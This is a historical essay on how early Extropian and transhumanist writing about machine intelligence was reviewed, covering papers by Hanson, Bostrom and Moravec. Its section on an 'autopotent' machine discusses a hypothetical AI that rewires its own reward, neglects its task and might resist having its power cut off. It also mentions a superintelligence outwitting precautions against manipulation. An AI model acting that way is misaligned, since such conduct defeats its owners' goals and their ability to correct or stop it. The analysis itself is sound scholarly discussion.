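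Joe Jenkins asked why Hanson had assumed that the machines, which would be sentient, were slaves, and how the results would change if they owned themselves and kept their wages. He also doubted that their numbers could grow as fast as employers wanted, because a mind might not tolerate seeing thousands of copies of itself. He conceded that a single willing mind would be enough to copy from, but thought that political and social reactions might stop the process anyway. Hanson replied at 10:05 the next morning, 17 hours after he had announced the paper. He wrote that he had not assumed slavery and that the results were the same with or without it. Governments might well intervene, he added, but the first step was to find out what would happen if they didn't.

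Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen, wrote at 14:45 that day. He set aside his own objections and referred Hanson to a paper in which Mark Gubrud argued that fully automated arms production would tempt rival powers to strike first. Yudkowsky added that the kind of growth Hanson described would shatter national economies and probably end in the violent deaths of a significant fraction of humanity. Hanson replied in under two hours. He had read Gubrud and corresponded with him at length, but was not persuaded, because technology was changing much faster than a thousand years earlier and it was not clear that wars had become worse. He also could not see how a prediction of war contradicted predictions about growth, wages and population.

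He was right that it didn't. But Yudkowsky had also mentioned that he thought this scenario, which he called a "Weak Singularity", was improbable. That challenged the paper's relevance, if not its logic. Hanson never had to address it in this exchange because Yudkowsky had chosen to leave his own objections out.

Mike Lorrey returned to the subject of slavery, arguing that if the machines were unpaid, humanity as a whole would live like aristocrats on their labour, which he thought preferable, at least at first. Hanson answered on Thursday evening that he did not see how this conflicted with anything he had written. Lorrey replied that if half the workforce were machines earning nothing and the other half people earning $30,000, the average wage would drop to $15,000 though no person had lost any money. He concluded that the paper was wrong to imply poverty for all. On Friday Hanson asked,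 "Perhaps you could read what I said before you disagree with it?" and pointed out that he had not implied this, since his results were compatible with people receiving all the consumption or only the same share per head as the machines.

The most useful comment came on Sunday evening from Doug Bailey, who said he knew only a little economics. Hanson's model was exogenous, meaning it took the pace of technological progress as given. Bailey asked whether an endogenous model, in which economic activity speeds up progress, would better suit an economy full of intelligent machines. He also asked about diminishing returns and about machines that would use capital more efficiently.

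Hanson thanked him the next morning. He said he had avoided endogenous models because they produce big accelerations more easily and economists agree less on how to build them, so readers might accuse him of rigging the result. He agreed that it would be interesting to try the simplest one. He also corrected Bailey on diminishing returns, which were part of the same question because eliminating them is the essence of endogenous models. Another message that Monday afternoon dealt with the efficient use of capital, which Hanson thought his model already covered. On Wednesday 7 October he defended his choice again, against J. Maxwell Legg, who thought that a lack of consensus was a reason to try more models. Hanson replied that he wanted a lower bound on growth, and that complicated models are harder to compare and evaluate.

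### What happened to the paper

Hanson revised the paper and retitled it *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In the new version, which still gives his Berkeley address, he thanks Bailey and Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, for helpful discussions. It contains a worked example of endogenous growth, which Hanson's reply to Bailey implies the September version lacked. For this example he used a model in which technology improves with production experience, rather than the one he had mentioned to Bailey, and found that it made the effects of machine intelligence far more dramatic. He then set it aside in favour of the cautious model, for the reason he had given on the list, and opened the new abstract by calling his estimates conservative.

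The other objections had less visible influence on the revised paper, if any. It does not discuss war. It says that the machines could be either autonomous or owned, and that people's incomes could rise rapidly if they kept their share of capital. Both points bear on the arguments with Jenkins and Lorrey, but Hanson may have had them in the paper from the start.

The paper also seems to be written for readers outside the Extropian circle. Hanson begins the introduction with the economist David Ricardo in 1821 and concedes that economists generally expect machines to go on raising the demand for skilled labour. But the paper's twelve references include one to *Extropy*, one to the *Journal of Transhumanism* and one to Hanson's own web page, none of which an economist could have found in a normal literature search.

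No journal seems to have published Hanson's *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, which a later bibliography lists as a 2001 report. In 2008, ten years after the week on the Extropians list, Hanson presented the economics of machine intelligence to a wide professional readership in *Economics Of The Singularity*. Chalmers counted that article among a handful of exceptions to academic neglect of the subject, although it appeared in IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers.

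### The readers Bostrom thanked

Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* shows similar signs of informal review. In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks everyone who commented on earlier versions and singles out Hal Finney, Robin Hanson, Carl Feynman, Anders Sandberg and Peter McCluskey for very helpful suggestions. All five belonged to the Extropians' circle, and all but Sandberg appear in Reboil's list of contributors to *Extropy* (Feynman for a spoof advertisement).

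These five came close to the mixed panel of reviewers that an editor would have struggled to find. Sandberg modelled neural networks, Hanson had done AI research at Lockheed and NASA, and the other three worked with computers. None was a professional philosopher. The acknowledgements show who Bostrom thought was competent to help, but not what any of them suggested or whether they did so on the list or in private. They are therefore much weaker evidence of criticism than the thread on Hanson's paper.

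### Compared with a journal's reviewers

The list's plainest advantage was speed. Hanson dealt with five readers in a week, and a journal editor might not have found the first referee by then. The exchanges were also public, unlike referees' reports, so anyone can still read Bailey's questions and Hanson's replies, see how quickly he replied, and judge who argued better. The list also brought in people whom no economics editor would have approached, and the one suggestion that clearly changed the paper came from a man who said he had no expertise.

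Editors, however, expect referees to read the paper, whereas Lorrey apparently argued from the abstract. None of the five readers questioned a step in the derivation, and Yudkowsky withheld the objections he thought important, which a referee could hardly have done in a report to an editor. Members answered whatever caught their interest. Hanson could also have ignored them all without consequence for the paper, which was already on his web page.

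Nobody selected which messages went out to the list. A message with a formal model attached went out the same way as a joke, and later readers of the archive had no guide to which messages mattered. Hanson's complaint of 11 September was about the related problem that, without an editor to insist on one question, members preferred to discuss their own.

The list's critics also shared many of its authors' assumptions. In the week's exchange no one asked whether machines could ever replace most human workers, probably the first question a referee from an economics journal would have asked. Bell and Taillandier describe the extropians' founding outlook as a fusion of transhumanism and libertarianism that drew on Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand and treated the free market as the most efficient way to coordinate people. Taillandier had already argued in *"Staring into the Singularity" and other Posthuman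 Tales* (2021) that transhumanist visions, though they look radical, stay within postwar liberal thought, and that one strand of them relies on the market's power to order knowledge. Such readers were unlikely to object much to an author who began by working out what would happen without political intervention.

This academic work helps correct the recollections of members and admirers, who tend to remember the list for the quality of its talk. Not all of it comes from sceptics. Bohan (2018) argues in *A history of transhumanism* that people should take transhumanist ideas very seriously. The work is a doctoral thesis from a modern history department and the first book-length account of the movement.

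Shared premises did not produce agreement. Jenkins expected a political backlash and Yudkowsky expected war, and both predictions were awkward for believers in spontaneous order. Some disagreements were more fundamental. On 6 December 1998 Bostrom told Yudkowsky on the list that a machine could be highly intelligent and still have no motive to act morally. Yudkowsky at that time thought superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent. In a 2004 post to a later mailing list, SL4, a writer who is evidently Yudkowsky called that belief a mistake, and said he would have made it whether or not people on the Extropians list had argued with him about it. He also warned that the more people press someone on a question, the more attention that person gives it, even when it is the wrong question. List members could repeat an objection but, unlike a referee, could not hold up a paper until its author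 met it.

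## Two papers Nick Bostrom put online in 1997 and 1998

In December 1998, Bostrom told Yudkowsky that a highly intelligent machine might have no motive to act morally. Whether it would have one was the kind of question he wanted philosophers to take up. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) had proposed "a new type of philosophy, a philosophy whose aim is prediction". He dated the essay 9 April 1997, early in his doctorate, and revised it that October and again in September 1998. In between, he put online *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which attempted one such prediction.

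### A vacant role for polymaths

Bostrom observed that some of the hardest problems facing society, including threats to the survival of intelligent life, belonged to no particular science. Scientists usually considered them too difficult, so politicians and the popular press took them over, or everyone ignored them. He thought consulting experts would not be enough, because a policy-maker who doesn't know the basic principles of each discipline cannot tell which expert's contribution matters. He saw a need for the "polymath", someone who would learn enough about many fields to work on such problems full time. He acknowledged that nobody can master all of science any more and that amateurs do not advance theoretical physics. He wanted specialists to carry on as before, but he also wanted a few first-class minds to devote themselves to the overview.

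Bostrom argued that philosophers should take up the study of technology's future, partly because of their discipline's history. They had always been free to pursue whatever interested them, and on a view he described as popular among philosophers, the sciences had developed one after another under this freedom before becoming independent. This new field could do the same. Philosophers were also trained to analyse arguments and clarify concepts, and some of their old problems proved to have implications for what will happen.

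His first example was the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived and John Leslie developed. Suppose one urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million, and nobody knows which is which. Someone draws a ball from one of them and gets number 7. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability that this is the ten-ball urn is now 99.999 per cent, because a 7 is 100,000 times as likely from ten balls as from a million. The argument treats people like the balls, numbered in order of birth. A person alive today is roughly number 60 billion, which is much more likely if 100 billion people will ever live than if many trillions will. Carter and Leslie conclude that an early end for humanity is more probable than people had thought. Bostrom had once believed he could explain what was wrong with this argument, but he was no longer certain.

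Another example also required biology. Nobody has seen any trace of an extraterrestrial civilisation, so Hanson had suggested that some very improbable step, a "Great Filter", stops almost every habitable planet from producing one that spreads through space. If life turned out to have begun independently on Mars, the origin of life would probably not be the improbable step, and the filter might lie in humanity's future. Bostrom tried to rule out other candidates, such as the step from human-like apes to civilised people, which was presumably easy because it took evolution only about two million years. He wrote that a philosopher could help to assess such inferences, but would first have to learn a great deal about evolution and the history of the atmosphere.

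He then called superintelligence an interesting discipline "which has yet to be founded". He asked whether the makers of a superintelligence could program it in advance to be good, whether it could outwit people who had taken strict precautions against manipulation, and whether people could use one superintelligence to control another. Researchers in AI safety now work on all three questions. He was right that no such discipline existed, but his reading had gaps. He cited Moravec, Minsky, Drexler and Hugo de Garis, a builder of artificial neural networks, but his references omit Good, Solomonoff and Vinge.

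### The charge of speculation

Bostrom expected readers to object that this was speculation and should be left to science-fiction writers. He replied that the thesis that nobody can know anything about these matters "is a philosophical proposition too", and that anyone who holds it must argue for it. This is a good answer to someone who dismisses the whole subject, but it would have done little to persuade a journal editor, who could accept that some facts about superintelligence are knowable and still doubt that a particular author knows them.

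Bostrom also wrote that the subject was no less legitimate academically than aesthetics or political philosophy. That may be so, but he was also making a forecast, which writers on aesthetics seldom do. He put the chance of superintelligence within 40 years at more than 50 per cent. Much later in the essay he made an argument that seems stronger, that people will base very consequential decisions on guesses about these issues whether they admit it or not, so they might as well inform those guesses with science wherever it applies. This is a reason to study the subject even if the study is expected to yield little certainty.

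Bostrom admitted that some of his reasoning was weak, calling his remarks on extraterrestrials "very speculative and flaky". He advised writers not to mislead outsiders about what was fantasy, speculation, reasonable extrapolation or established science, but didn't always make the distinction clear himself. As evidence that AI was "beginning to get really hot", he mentioned two projects, neither of which came close to its goal. Cog was an American robot whose builders hoped it would soon match the non-linguistic behaviour of a two-year-old, and de Garis's project in Japan aimed to build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001.

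### A machine that can rewire its own reward

To show what a philosopher could do, Bostrom worked through one problem about motivation. He imagined an "autopotent" superintelligence, his term for one that understands its own architecture well and can change any part of it, perhaps with a robot arm or by rewriting its program. Its owners ask it to solve a hard physics problem and promise it pleasure if it succeeds. If pleasure is its ultimate goal, he argued, it will notice that it can get pleasure much faster by switching it on directly, at maximum intensity and for as long as it likes. If it believes that its supervisors will not interfere, it will lose all interest in physics.

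Bostrom concluded that "no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic hedonist". He proposed giving the machine an external goal instead. If its ultimate goal is for the problem to be solved, it has no reason to tamper with itself to feel pleased or to believe falsely that it has found the solution, because neither would achieve that goal. Pleasure could still play some part if the machine also valued leaving its own motivation alone.

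The reasoning is careful, and its premises are explicit enough for a critic to challenge. The conclusion follows if the system wants only the pleasure, can produce it itself, and will choose the most effective means. The distinction between wanting a state of the world and wanting a signal that reports it is real and useful, and AI researchers now discuss the problem as "wireheading".

However, the argument depends mostly on its premises. Bostrom assumed that the owners can decide what a machine ultimately wants, and that a machine they train with rewards will want the rewards. Both are partly questions about how real machines learn, which conceptual analysis cannot settle. The word "stable" is also doubtful. A machine in permanent bliss might be stable but useless to its owners, and it might still take an interest in the outside world because somebody there could cut off its power. Bostrom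 hinted at this danger in his condition about the supervisors but did not develop it. He also did not say how to specify an external goal so that the machine pursues the goal itself and not some measurement of it.

Bostrom called the views in the example "naive, oversimplified and very preliminary", which is fair. The example shows that a philosopher could make claims about superintelligence specific enough to be wrong, but it doesn't support his 50 per cent estimate or any other forecast of when such machines will exist.

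Academic philosophers did talk to Bostrom about some of these ideas. In the acknowledgements he thanks Leslie, Derek Parfit of Oxford, and Nancy Cartwright and Colin Howson of his own department, along with several extropians. He does not say what each of them discussed with him, and since the essay covers many topics, they may have talked about the doomsday argument or cosmology. A journal editor would also have had trouble with the last section, where he presents transhumanism and invites readers to make their work relevant to its goals.

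### How much computing a brain does

In the essay, Bostrom had warned that some writers on extraterrestrials produced numbers that "give a false sense of achieved rigor". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* is full of numbers. In it Bostrom set out the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, beginning with the question of when computers would match the brain's raw power. He multiplied four rough figures:

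10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses per neuron × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second

A synapse is a connection between neurons. Bostrom gave the result as 10¹⁷ operations per second and treated it as a rough upper bound, because neurons often fire in large groups to overcome background noise, so much of their signaling may be redundant.

Bostrom used Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second, which the *Journal of Transhumanism* was about to publish, as his lower bound. Moravec had compared the retina with robot vision programs that detect edges, as the retina does, and scaled up the computing they need to the whole brain. This works out to 1,000 operations per second for each neuron. Bostrom expected the retina to be more efficient than the rest of the brain, since evolution had presumably optimised a low-level task such as finding edges more thoroughly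 than abstract thought.

The rest is a calculation with Moore's law, which Bostrom takes to mean that computing speed doubles every 18 months, or every 12 on the most recent data. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. To reach 10¹⁴, speed had to grow 67-fold, which takes 6.1 doublings.

| Operations per second | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if speed doubles every 18 months |
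|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 |

Bostrom gave 2004 to 2008 for the lower bound and 2015 to 2024 for the upper. The first range should end in 2007. The second matches the exact product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, so he seems to have calculated with that figure and printed the rounded one. Both errors are small, but they appear in the December 1997 draft and are still on his website, so either nobody checked the arithmetic or nobody thought them worth correcting.

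The method tolerates much bigger errors than these. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as Bostrom thought, the date moves by only 3.3 doublings, or three to five years. The pace of doubling matters more, because 17 doublings take 8.5 years longer at 18 months each than at 12.

### The weaker steps in the hardware forecast

For the upper bound, Bostrom counted each bit passing between neurons as an operation. A computer might need many operations to work out what a neuron does with a signal, or it might reproduce the same behaviour with fewer. He thought simple standardised units could probably replace neurons, but said this was a bet.

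The lower bound has a more serious problem, which Bostrom mentions but does not account for in his dates. To get by with 10¹⁴ operations, programmers would have to replace groups of 1,000 neurons with something that does the same job with less computation. He conceded that they might not learn how to do this until they had built a whole artificial brain. The shortcut would then come too late for the first human-level machine, and the date of 2004 would mean very little.

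He also doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012. He expected chip makers to reach the limits of existing silicon technology around 2007, and he listed possible ways past them, including X-ray lithography, stacked layers of circuits, new materials such as gallium arsenide, and large numbers of ordinary processors working in parallel. Yet his upper dates, 2015 and 2024, depend on the law holding after about 2012. In the conclusion he wrote only that there was no direct reason to suppose the law would fail.

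The dates refer to the world's fastest supercomputers. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers would have machines of the same power. In the slowest case, this moves the date from 2024 to 2034, just outside the first third of the century, the period given in the paper's abstract. He did, however, expect some optimisation to bring the upper dates forward.

### Fifteen years for the software

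Fast hardware is useless without the right program. Bostrom had little hope for systems like CYC, a database into which a team had been typing facts and rules for over a decade. He preferred machines that learn as a child does, by interacting with people and objects. Researchers usually trained artificial neural networks with backpropagation, an algorithm that adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. Bostrom thought that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but that it "doesn't scale well". Instead, he hoped neuroscientists would discover the brain's own learning rules, perhaps only two or three, and the structure a brain needs at birth.

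The plan would fail if evolution had built a vast amount of specialised design into the brain, because researchers would then have to copy all of it. Bostrom gave several reasons to think it had not. When experimenters redirected the visual nerves of newborn ferrets to the hearing part of the brain, that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex looks much the same across regions and even across species, and humans outstripped other apes too quickly for evolution to have added much detailed content.

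These findings are real, but they are much better evidence of how much there was to learn than of how long it would take. Bostrom offered "a wild guess: something like fifteen years", which meant 2012. In support, he pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982 and that better instruments were on the way. But rapid progress over the previous fifteen years does not show how much was left to learn. He was also inconsistent about the date. In the hardware section he suggested that neuroscientists might know enough between 2004 and 2008 and referred readers to the next section for the reasons, but that section gives 2012.

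The rest of the forecast depends on this guess, because computers as powerful as a brain will not think until someone knows what software to run on them. Replacing fifteen years with fifty would lead to a very different conclusion from the same hardware figures, and nothing in the paper rules out the longer estimate.

Bostrom also used the hardware estimate to explain why AI had disappointed people in the 1970s and 1980s. AI researchers then had computers that ran about a million operations per second, roughly the power of an insect's brain, so they could not have achieved human-level AI whatever they did. If his estimate is right, their failure was no evidence against AI on faster machines. But Bostrom wrote that the cause of the failure was disappearing. His own discussion of software suggests that they also failed because nobody knew how to make a machine learn well enough, which faster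 chips alone would not fix.

The paper moves quickly from human-level AI to superintelligence. Even without better programs, faster chips would produce what Bostrom called "weak superintelligence", a mind with human abilities that runs much faster. Machines could also copy skills from one another without repeating the training. He thought people would build such machines for profit or military advantage, probably even if nobody could guarantee that the machines would never harm human beings. He mentioned the possible threat to humanity's survival but did not analyse it, because his subject was when superintelligence would arrive.

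### The forecast in late 2026

Bostrom's forecast of computing speed held up well. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, well above Moravec's figure and within Bostrom's range of dates. On the standard ranking of supercomputers, America's Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018 and Japan's Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. Both dates fall between 2015 and 2024. From the machine of December 1997 to Fugaku, speed doubled about every fifteen months, halfway between the two rates Bostrom assumed. These speeds do not confirm his estimate of what a brain requires.

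The software forecast is harder to score. By 2012 neuroscientists had not produced a set of learning rules from which anyone could build a human-level mind, but a different method, backpropagation, was working. That year a network of about 650,000 artificial neurons, trained with backpropagation by three researchers in Toronto, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Today's language models use the same method at a far larger scale. Bostrom was right to prefer learning to hand-written rules and to expect that a learning machine would need fairly little built-in structure. But he was wrong about the algorithm, and the discoveries about the brain that he was waiting for turned out to be unnecessary.

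AI systems now outdo leading human specialists at a growing number of intellectual tasks, but they do not yet do so in practically every field, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. The first third of the century runs until 2033, so the forecast is still open. It looks much more plausible than it did ten years ago, but mostly because of a development that Bostrom did not anticipate in the paper.

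### Where the two papers appeared

Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as the earliest of his journal papers, in volume 2 of the *International Journal of Futures Studies*, 1998. It gives no page numbers. A copy of *Nick Bostrom's home page* from about March 2003 has "Future" in the singular in the journal's name. García Landa's *A Bibliography of Literary Theory, Criticism and Philology* also uses the singular, and lists only Bostrom's article under the journal's name. The journal's editor, publisher and other contents remain untraced.

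A reader today cannot easily find out whether any specialist assessed the paper or what text the journal printed. The journal may still have existed and had referees, since small journals often disappear, especially those that began in the early years of the web. Bostrom, then a doctoral student, could list the publication on his CV, which must have been of some use. But it did little to bring the paper to other academics, who would have had trouble finding the journal and could read the paper on his website for free.

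"How Long Before Superintelligence?" appeared in Danish and Russian in 1999. *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* reprinted it in 2006, on pages 11 to 30, with a new postscript. The abstract on the publisher's page for Bostrom still places superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century", which, read literally in 2006, meant by 2133.

*Predictions from Philosophy?*, an essay on superintelligence and space colonisation, appeared in a more surprising outlet, volume 7 of *Colloquia Manilana*. Bostrom's CV gives the year as 1999, and his home page gives 2000. Letran Manila, a Dominican college in the Philippines, describes the journal as the official academic journal of the Dominican order's Institute of Preaching. Bostrom doesn't count the essay among his journal papers. On his 2003 home page he labelled it "Popular" and filed it under "Miscellaneous & old hat", while he labelled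 *How Long Before Superintelligence?* "Academic". He doesn't mention in either list that he first offered either paper to a leading philosophy journal, so nothing here shows that one turned him away.

### What changed after December 1997

Another person's website preserves the 10 December 1997 draft, Bostrom (1997), which can be compared with the text now on Bostrom's own site. Both versions have the same figures, dates and fifteen-year guess. The later version has a more academic tone and often replaces "I" with "the author". Bostrom removed both de Garis's word "artilects", for artificial intellects, and his idea that people might fight a great war over whether to build them. Bostrom also removed a claim that nanotechnology would quickly produce superior intelligence, and added more neuroscience.

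Some changes made the paper more accurate. In the draft, Bostrom calls Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, "perfectly scaleable", but in the later text he writes only that it "might" scale better than backpropagation. The draft adds three years for a tenfold error in the brain estimate, and the later text adds three to five, which covers both rates of doubling. Bostrom also inserted a correction in brackets where a passage he quoted from Moravec had computer power per dollar falling when it should have been rising. A referee might have asked for changes like these, or Bostrom may have made them on his own. The site gives the date of the 1998 revision but does not list what he revised.

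After that, Bostrom mostly left the argument alone and added dated postscripts, so readers can still compare the original forecast with what happened. In October 1998 he reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered a machine of 10¹³ operations per second for 2000, roughly on his trend. In August 2000 he wrote that hardware was progressing somewhat faster than expected and that IBM planned a computer of more than 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 2005. In his October 2005 postscript, he gave the speed that IBM's record-holder had reached, which was about a quarter of 10¹⁵. He correctly noted that it had overtaken Moravec's estimate but did not mention the shortfall.

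The 2005 postscript contains another calculation that an independent reader should have checked. Blue Brain, a Swiss project, planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail on a computer performing 2.28 × 10¹³ operations per second. Bostrom scaled this up to the entire brain and got about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. With the 10¹¹ neurons he assumes elsewhere in the paper, the answer is about 2 × 10²⁰. Either he used fewer neurons without saying so, or he made a tenfold arithmetic error.

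Bostrom wrote the paper's postscripts himself, so he chose which of its claims to revisit. The first two are almost entirely about hardware, where his forecast was doing well. In the third, he admitted that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI and that much of the paper could now be rewritten, but he did not return to his fifteen-year guess. He added nothing when the fifteen years ended in 2012, and his dismissal of backpropagation remains in the paper without comment. The page also lists his later Oxford affiliation above an argument he wrote as a student in London, so a newcomer may take it for the work of an established professor.

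In the last postscript, dated 12 March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had not meant to deny that there could be a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50 per cent. This doesn't strictly contradict the essay of 1997 and 1998, since 40 years from then runs to 2037 or 2038, but the emphasis is very different. The postscript came two years after the reprint in *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations*, so people who read the paper there get the case for superintelligence by 2033 without learning that Bostrom thought it less likely than not.

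## The Journal of Transhumanism, 1998 to 2004

Bostrom helped to start an association and a journal between the first draft of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in December 1997 and its revision in October 1998. On 2 February 1998 he told a mailing list that the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) was ready for an unofficial announcement. Its stated aim was to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". The WTA would also hold conferences, encourage informed media coverage and publish a *Journal of Transhumanism*. Membership was free, the website was unfinished, and Bostrom was still looking for a logo designer.

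The aim was odd as well as ambitious, because transhumanism is a cause, and universities create departments for fields of study such as politics, not for causes such as liberalism. The mission statement also promised research into "the science and philosophy of the future", which people could do regardless of their views on transhumanism, but it did not separate this research from the cause. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom later described the more modest goal of making the movement academically respectable, open to people of any politics, and free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings.

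They also hoped to publish a book. In June 1998 Thom Quinn, another member of the list, suggested a collection of transhumanist essays, and Sandberg offered his support. By October Quinn and Bostrom were editing it together. In *Last Call for Papers*, Quinn (1998) said that *The Philosophy of Transhumanism: A Reader* would get transhumanism recognised as a legitimate philosophy, world-view and lifestyle. The editors had chosen a plain title so that people could find the book in a library. They gave authors twelve more days to send essays. The call named no publisher, but the editors promised to share the profits equally and were "very certain" there would be some.

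That book seems never to have appeared. In March 2010, More sent another mailing list a message titled *The Transhumanist Reader* (More 2010), asking for suggestions for a separate collection that he hoped to place with an academic publisher. Wiley-Blackwell published it as *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), after transhumanists had waited fifteen years for an academic reader. Its editors were More and Natasha Vita-More, not those of the earlier book, and Bostrom and Sandberg contributed chapters.

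### How the journal worked

The journal came together much faster. Moravec's paper arrived before Bostrom had announced the association, and readers could download it free in March 1998. Each of the first twelve volumes contained a single article, so "volume 12" refers to the twelfth article, from September 2002, and not to the journal's twelfth year.

Reviewers assessed submissions before publication. After publication, anyone could send in a comment, which the journal posted beside the article with the author's reply. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, an established journal, had long printed commentaries in a similar way, but its editors chose the commentators. When the *Journal of Transhumanism* published volume 2 in June 1998, Bostrom (1998), in *Volume 2 of the JTH!*, instead asked people on the mailing list to send a note "if you feel competent".

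Hanson had taken over as chief editor by October. In *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism*, written when the journal had published two articles, Hanson (1998) hoped it would earn a reputation for academic quality and said it particularly needed reviewers because its subject covered so many fields. He asked volunteers to send a paragraph on what they knew and why they considered themselves knowledgeable, citing, for example, degrees, publications or projects. The slowest evaluation so far had taken three weeks, while other journals often took months.

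Hanson advertised for referees on a mailing list. An editor of a philosophy journal would not normally do this, but he had few alternatives, and he could still turn down anyone who sent an unconvincing paragraph. However, most people who saw the appeal already belonged to the circle that wrote the papers.

### Moravec's article

In the first volume, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He derived his estimate from the retina in four steps:

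1. The human retina processes about ten images a second and detects edges or movement at a million points in each.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10 × 1,000,000 × 100 instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS.

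Bostrom used this figure, 10¹⁴ operations per second, as his lower bound. Moravec thought that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computers seemed to be doubling in power every year, so he expected brains at that price in the 2020s. The hardware forecast was about right. The RTX 5090, a graphics card that Nvidia put on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs roughly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second, though only on work that splits into thousands of parallel parts.

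Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, but the check is weak evidence for it. When playing chess, the machine was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and it played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the match supported the estimate. But he had no independent reason to choose a thirtieth. If his figure had been ten times larger, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have fitted just as well.

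He also attributed AI's slow progress to a lack of computing power. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, AI researchers worked with computers of about 1 MIPS, because their budgets for each machine shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. After 1990 the power available to them doubled yearly and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. He compared advancing computer performance to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction on the peaks, which he expected the water to cover within another half century. He proposed building arks, and referred readers to his forthcoming book for the details.

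The article stops at machines that match people. It does not discuss what machines might do after surpassing them, or whether humanity would survive.

### What the first reviewer and the first readers said

Sandberg was probably one of the journal's reviewers for this article. His remarks in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* are dated 10 March 1998, eight days before the next comment and nearly two weeks before Bostrom announced the issue. Moravec also calls him "the reviewer" in his answer. The page therefore gives a rare look at what peer review at the journal involved.

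Sandberg found the essay readable "on a popular level" and asked for more references. He doubted that the retina, a flat and highly optimised tissue, could represent the dense network of the cortex. He offered another estimate, based on columns of about 100 neurons each:

10⁸ columns × 10⁶ links per column × 100 signals per second = 10¹⁶ signals per second

At one instruction per signal, this comes to 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. If computing power doubled every year, the difference would delay Moravec's date by less than seven years. Sandberg also corrected a point of biology, writing that the developing brain seems to trim connections rather than whole neurons.

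Moravec seems to have changed little. The published article still describes neurons as being "trimmed away as skills are learned", and it cites two works, one of them his own book. It describes quantum computing with magnetic resonance without citing a source, although Sandberg had asked for a reference to a 1997 result on the subject.

The reviewer, Sandberg, also made a mistake. He thought that the brain had only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that 100 million MIPS might be ten or a hundred times too small. On the published figures, his ratio implies that the estimate was too large, because 1,000 MIPS multiplied by 10,000 is only 10 million. Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons, but neither he nor anyone else on the page mentioned the mistake.

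Hanson (1998) criticised Moravec's article harshly, writing that its major flaw was that it "does not attempt to be scholarly", by which he meant that Moravec had not anticipated objections. Moravec cheerfully agreed that it was a popular chapter, and said he was better at making up ideas than at fighting for them.

Hanson then raised two objections of his own. First, if progress depends on the computer that a typical researcher has, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Second, Moravec had drawn his evidence from chess, vision and speech, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the obstacle there. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster machines might not help much with those.

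Moravec answered the first objection with a small model. In it, 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, computing power per dollar doubles every year, and human-level AI requires 100 million MIPS. Their computers reach that level in year 20. If funders keep only ten researchers and give each a machine a hundred times as powerful, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson called this the start of a model, but said it still lacked the number of trials, their cost, and how the number of trials varied with the number of researchers. He said that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop work now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

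Five other people commented. Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at a Polish university, pointed out that Japan's Fifth Generation project had also advertised its machines' speed, and that little came of it. He thought speed was necessary but the program's structure mattered too. Paul Hughes suggested that structures inside neurons might do much of the computing, and Duch replied that he saw no evidence for this. A year later a reader asked how best to achieve "virtual immortality".

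The intelligence explosion came up only in a comment by David Villa. If $20 million would buy a machine close to human level, he wrote, $30 million or $40 million might buy one beyond it, and the process could then "bootstrap" to very powerful minds. Moravec's reply was mainly about money. He wrote that nobody "outside a small circle of irrelevant goofballs" expected AI to produce anything comparable to the atomic bomb, so nobody would pay for it.

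The commentary is better criticism than the week of Extropians messages about Hanson's growth paper. The commenters had read the article, and some questioned its central inference. But most of the commentary came too late to improve the text, and Moravec had no obligation to revise it. The reviewer's objections seem to have been advice rather than conditions for publication.

### Twelve articles in five years

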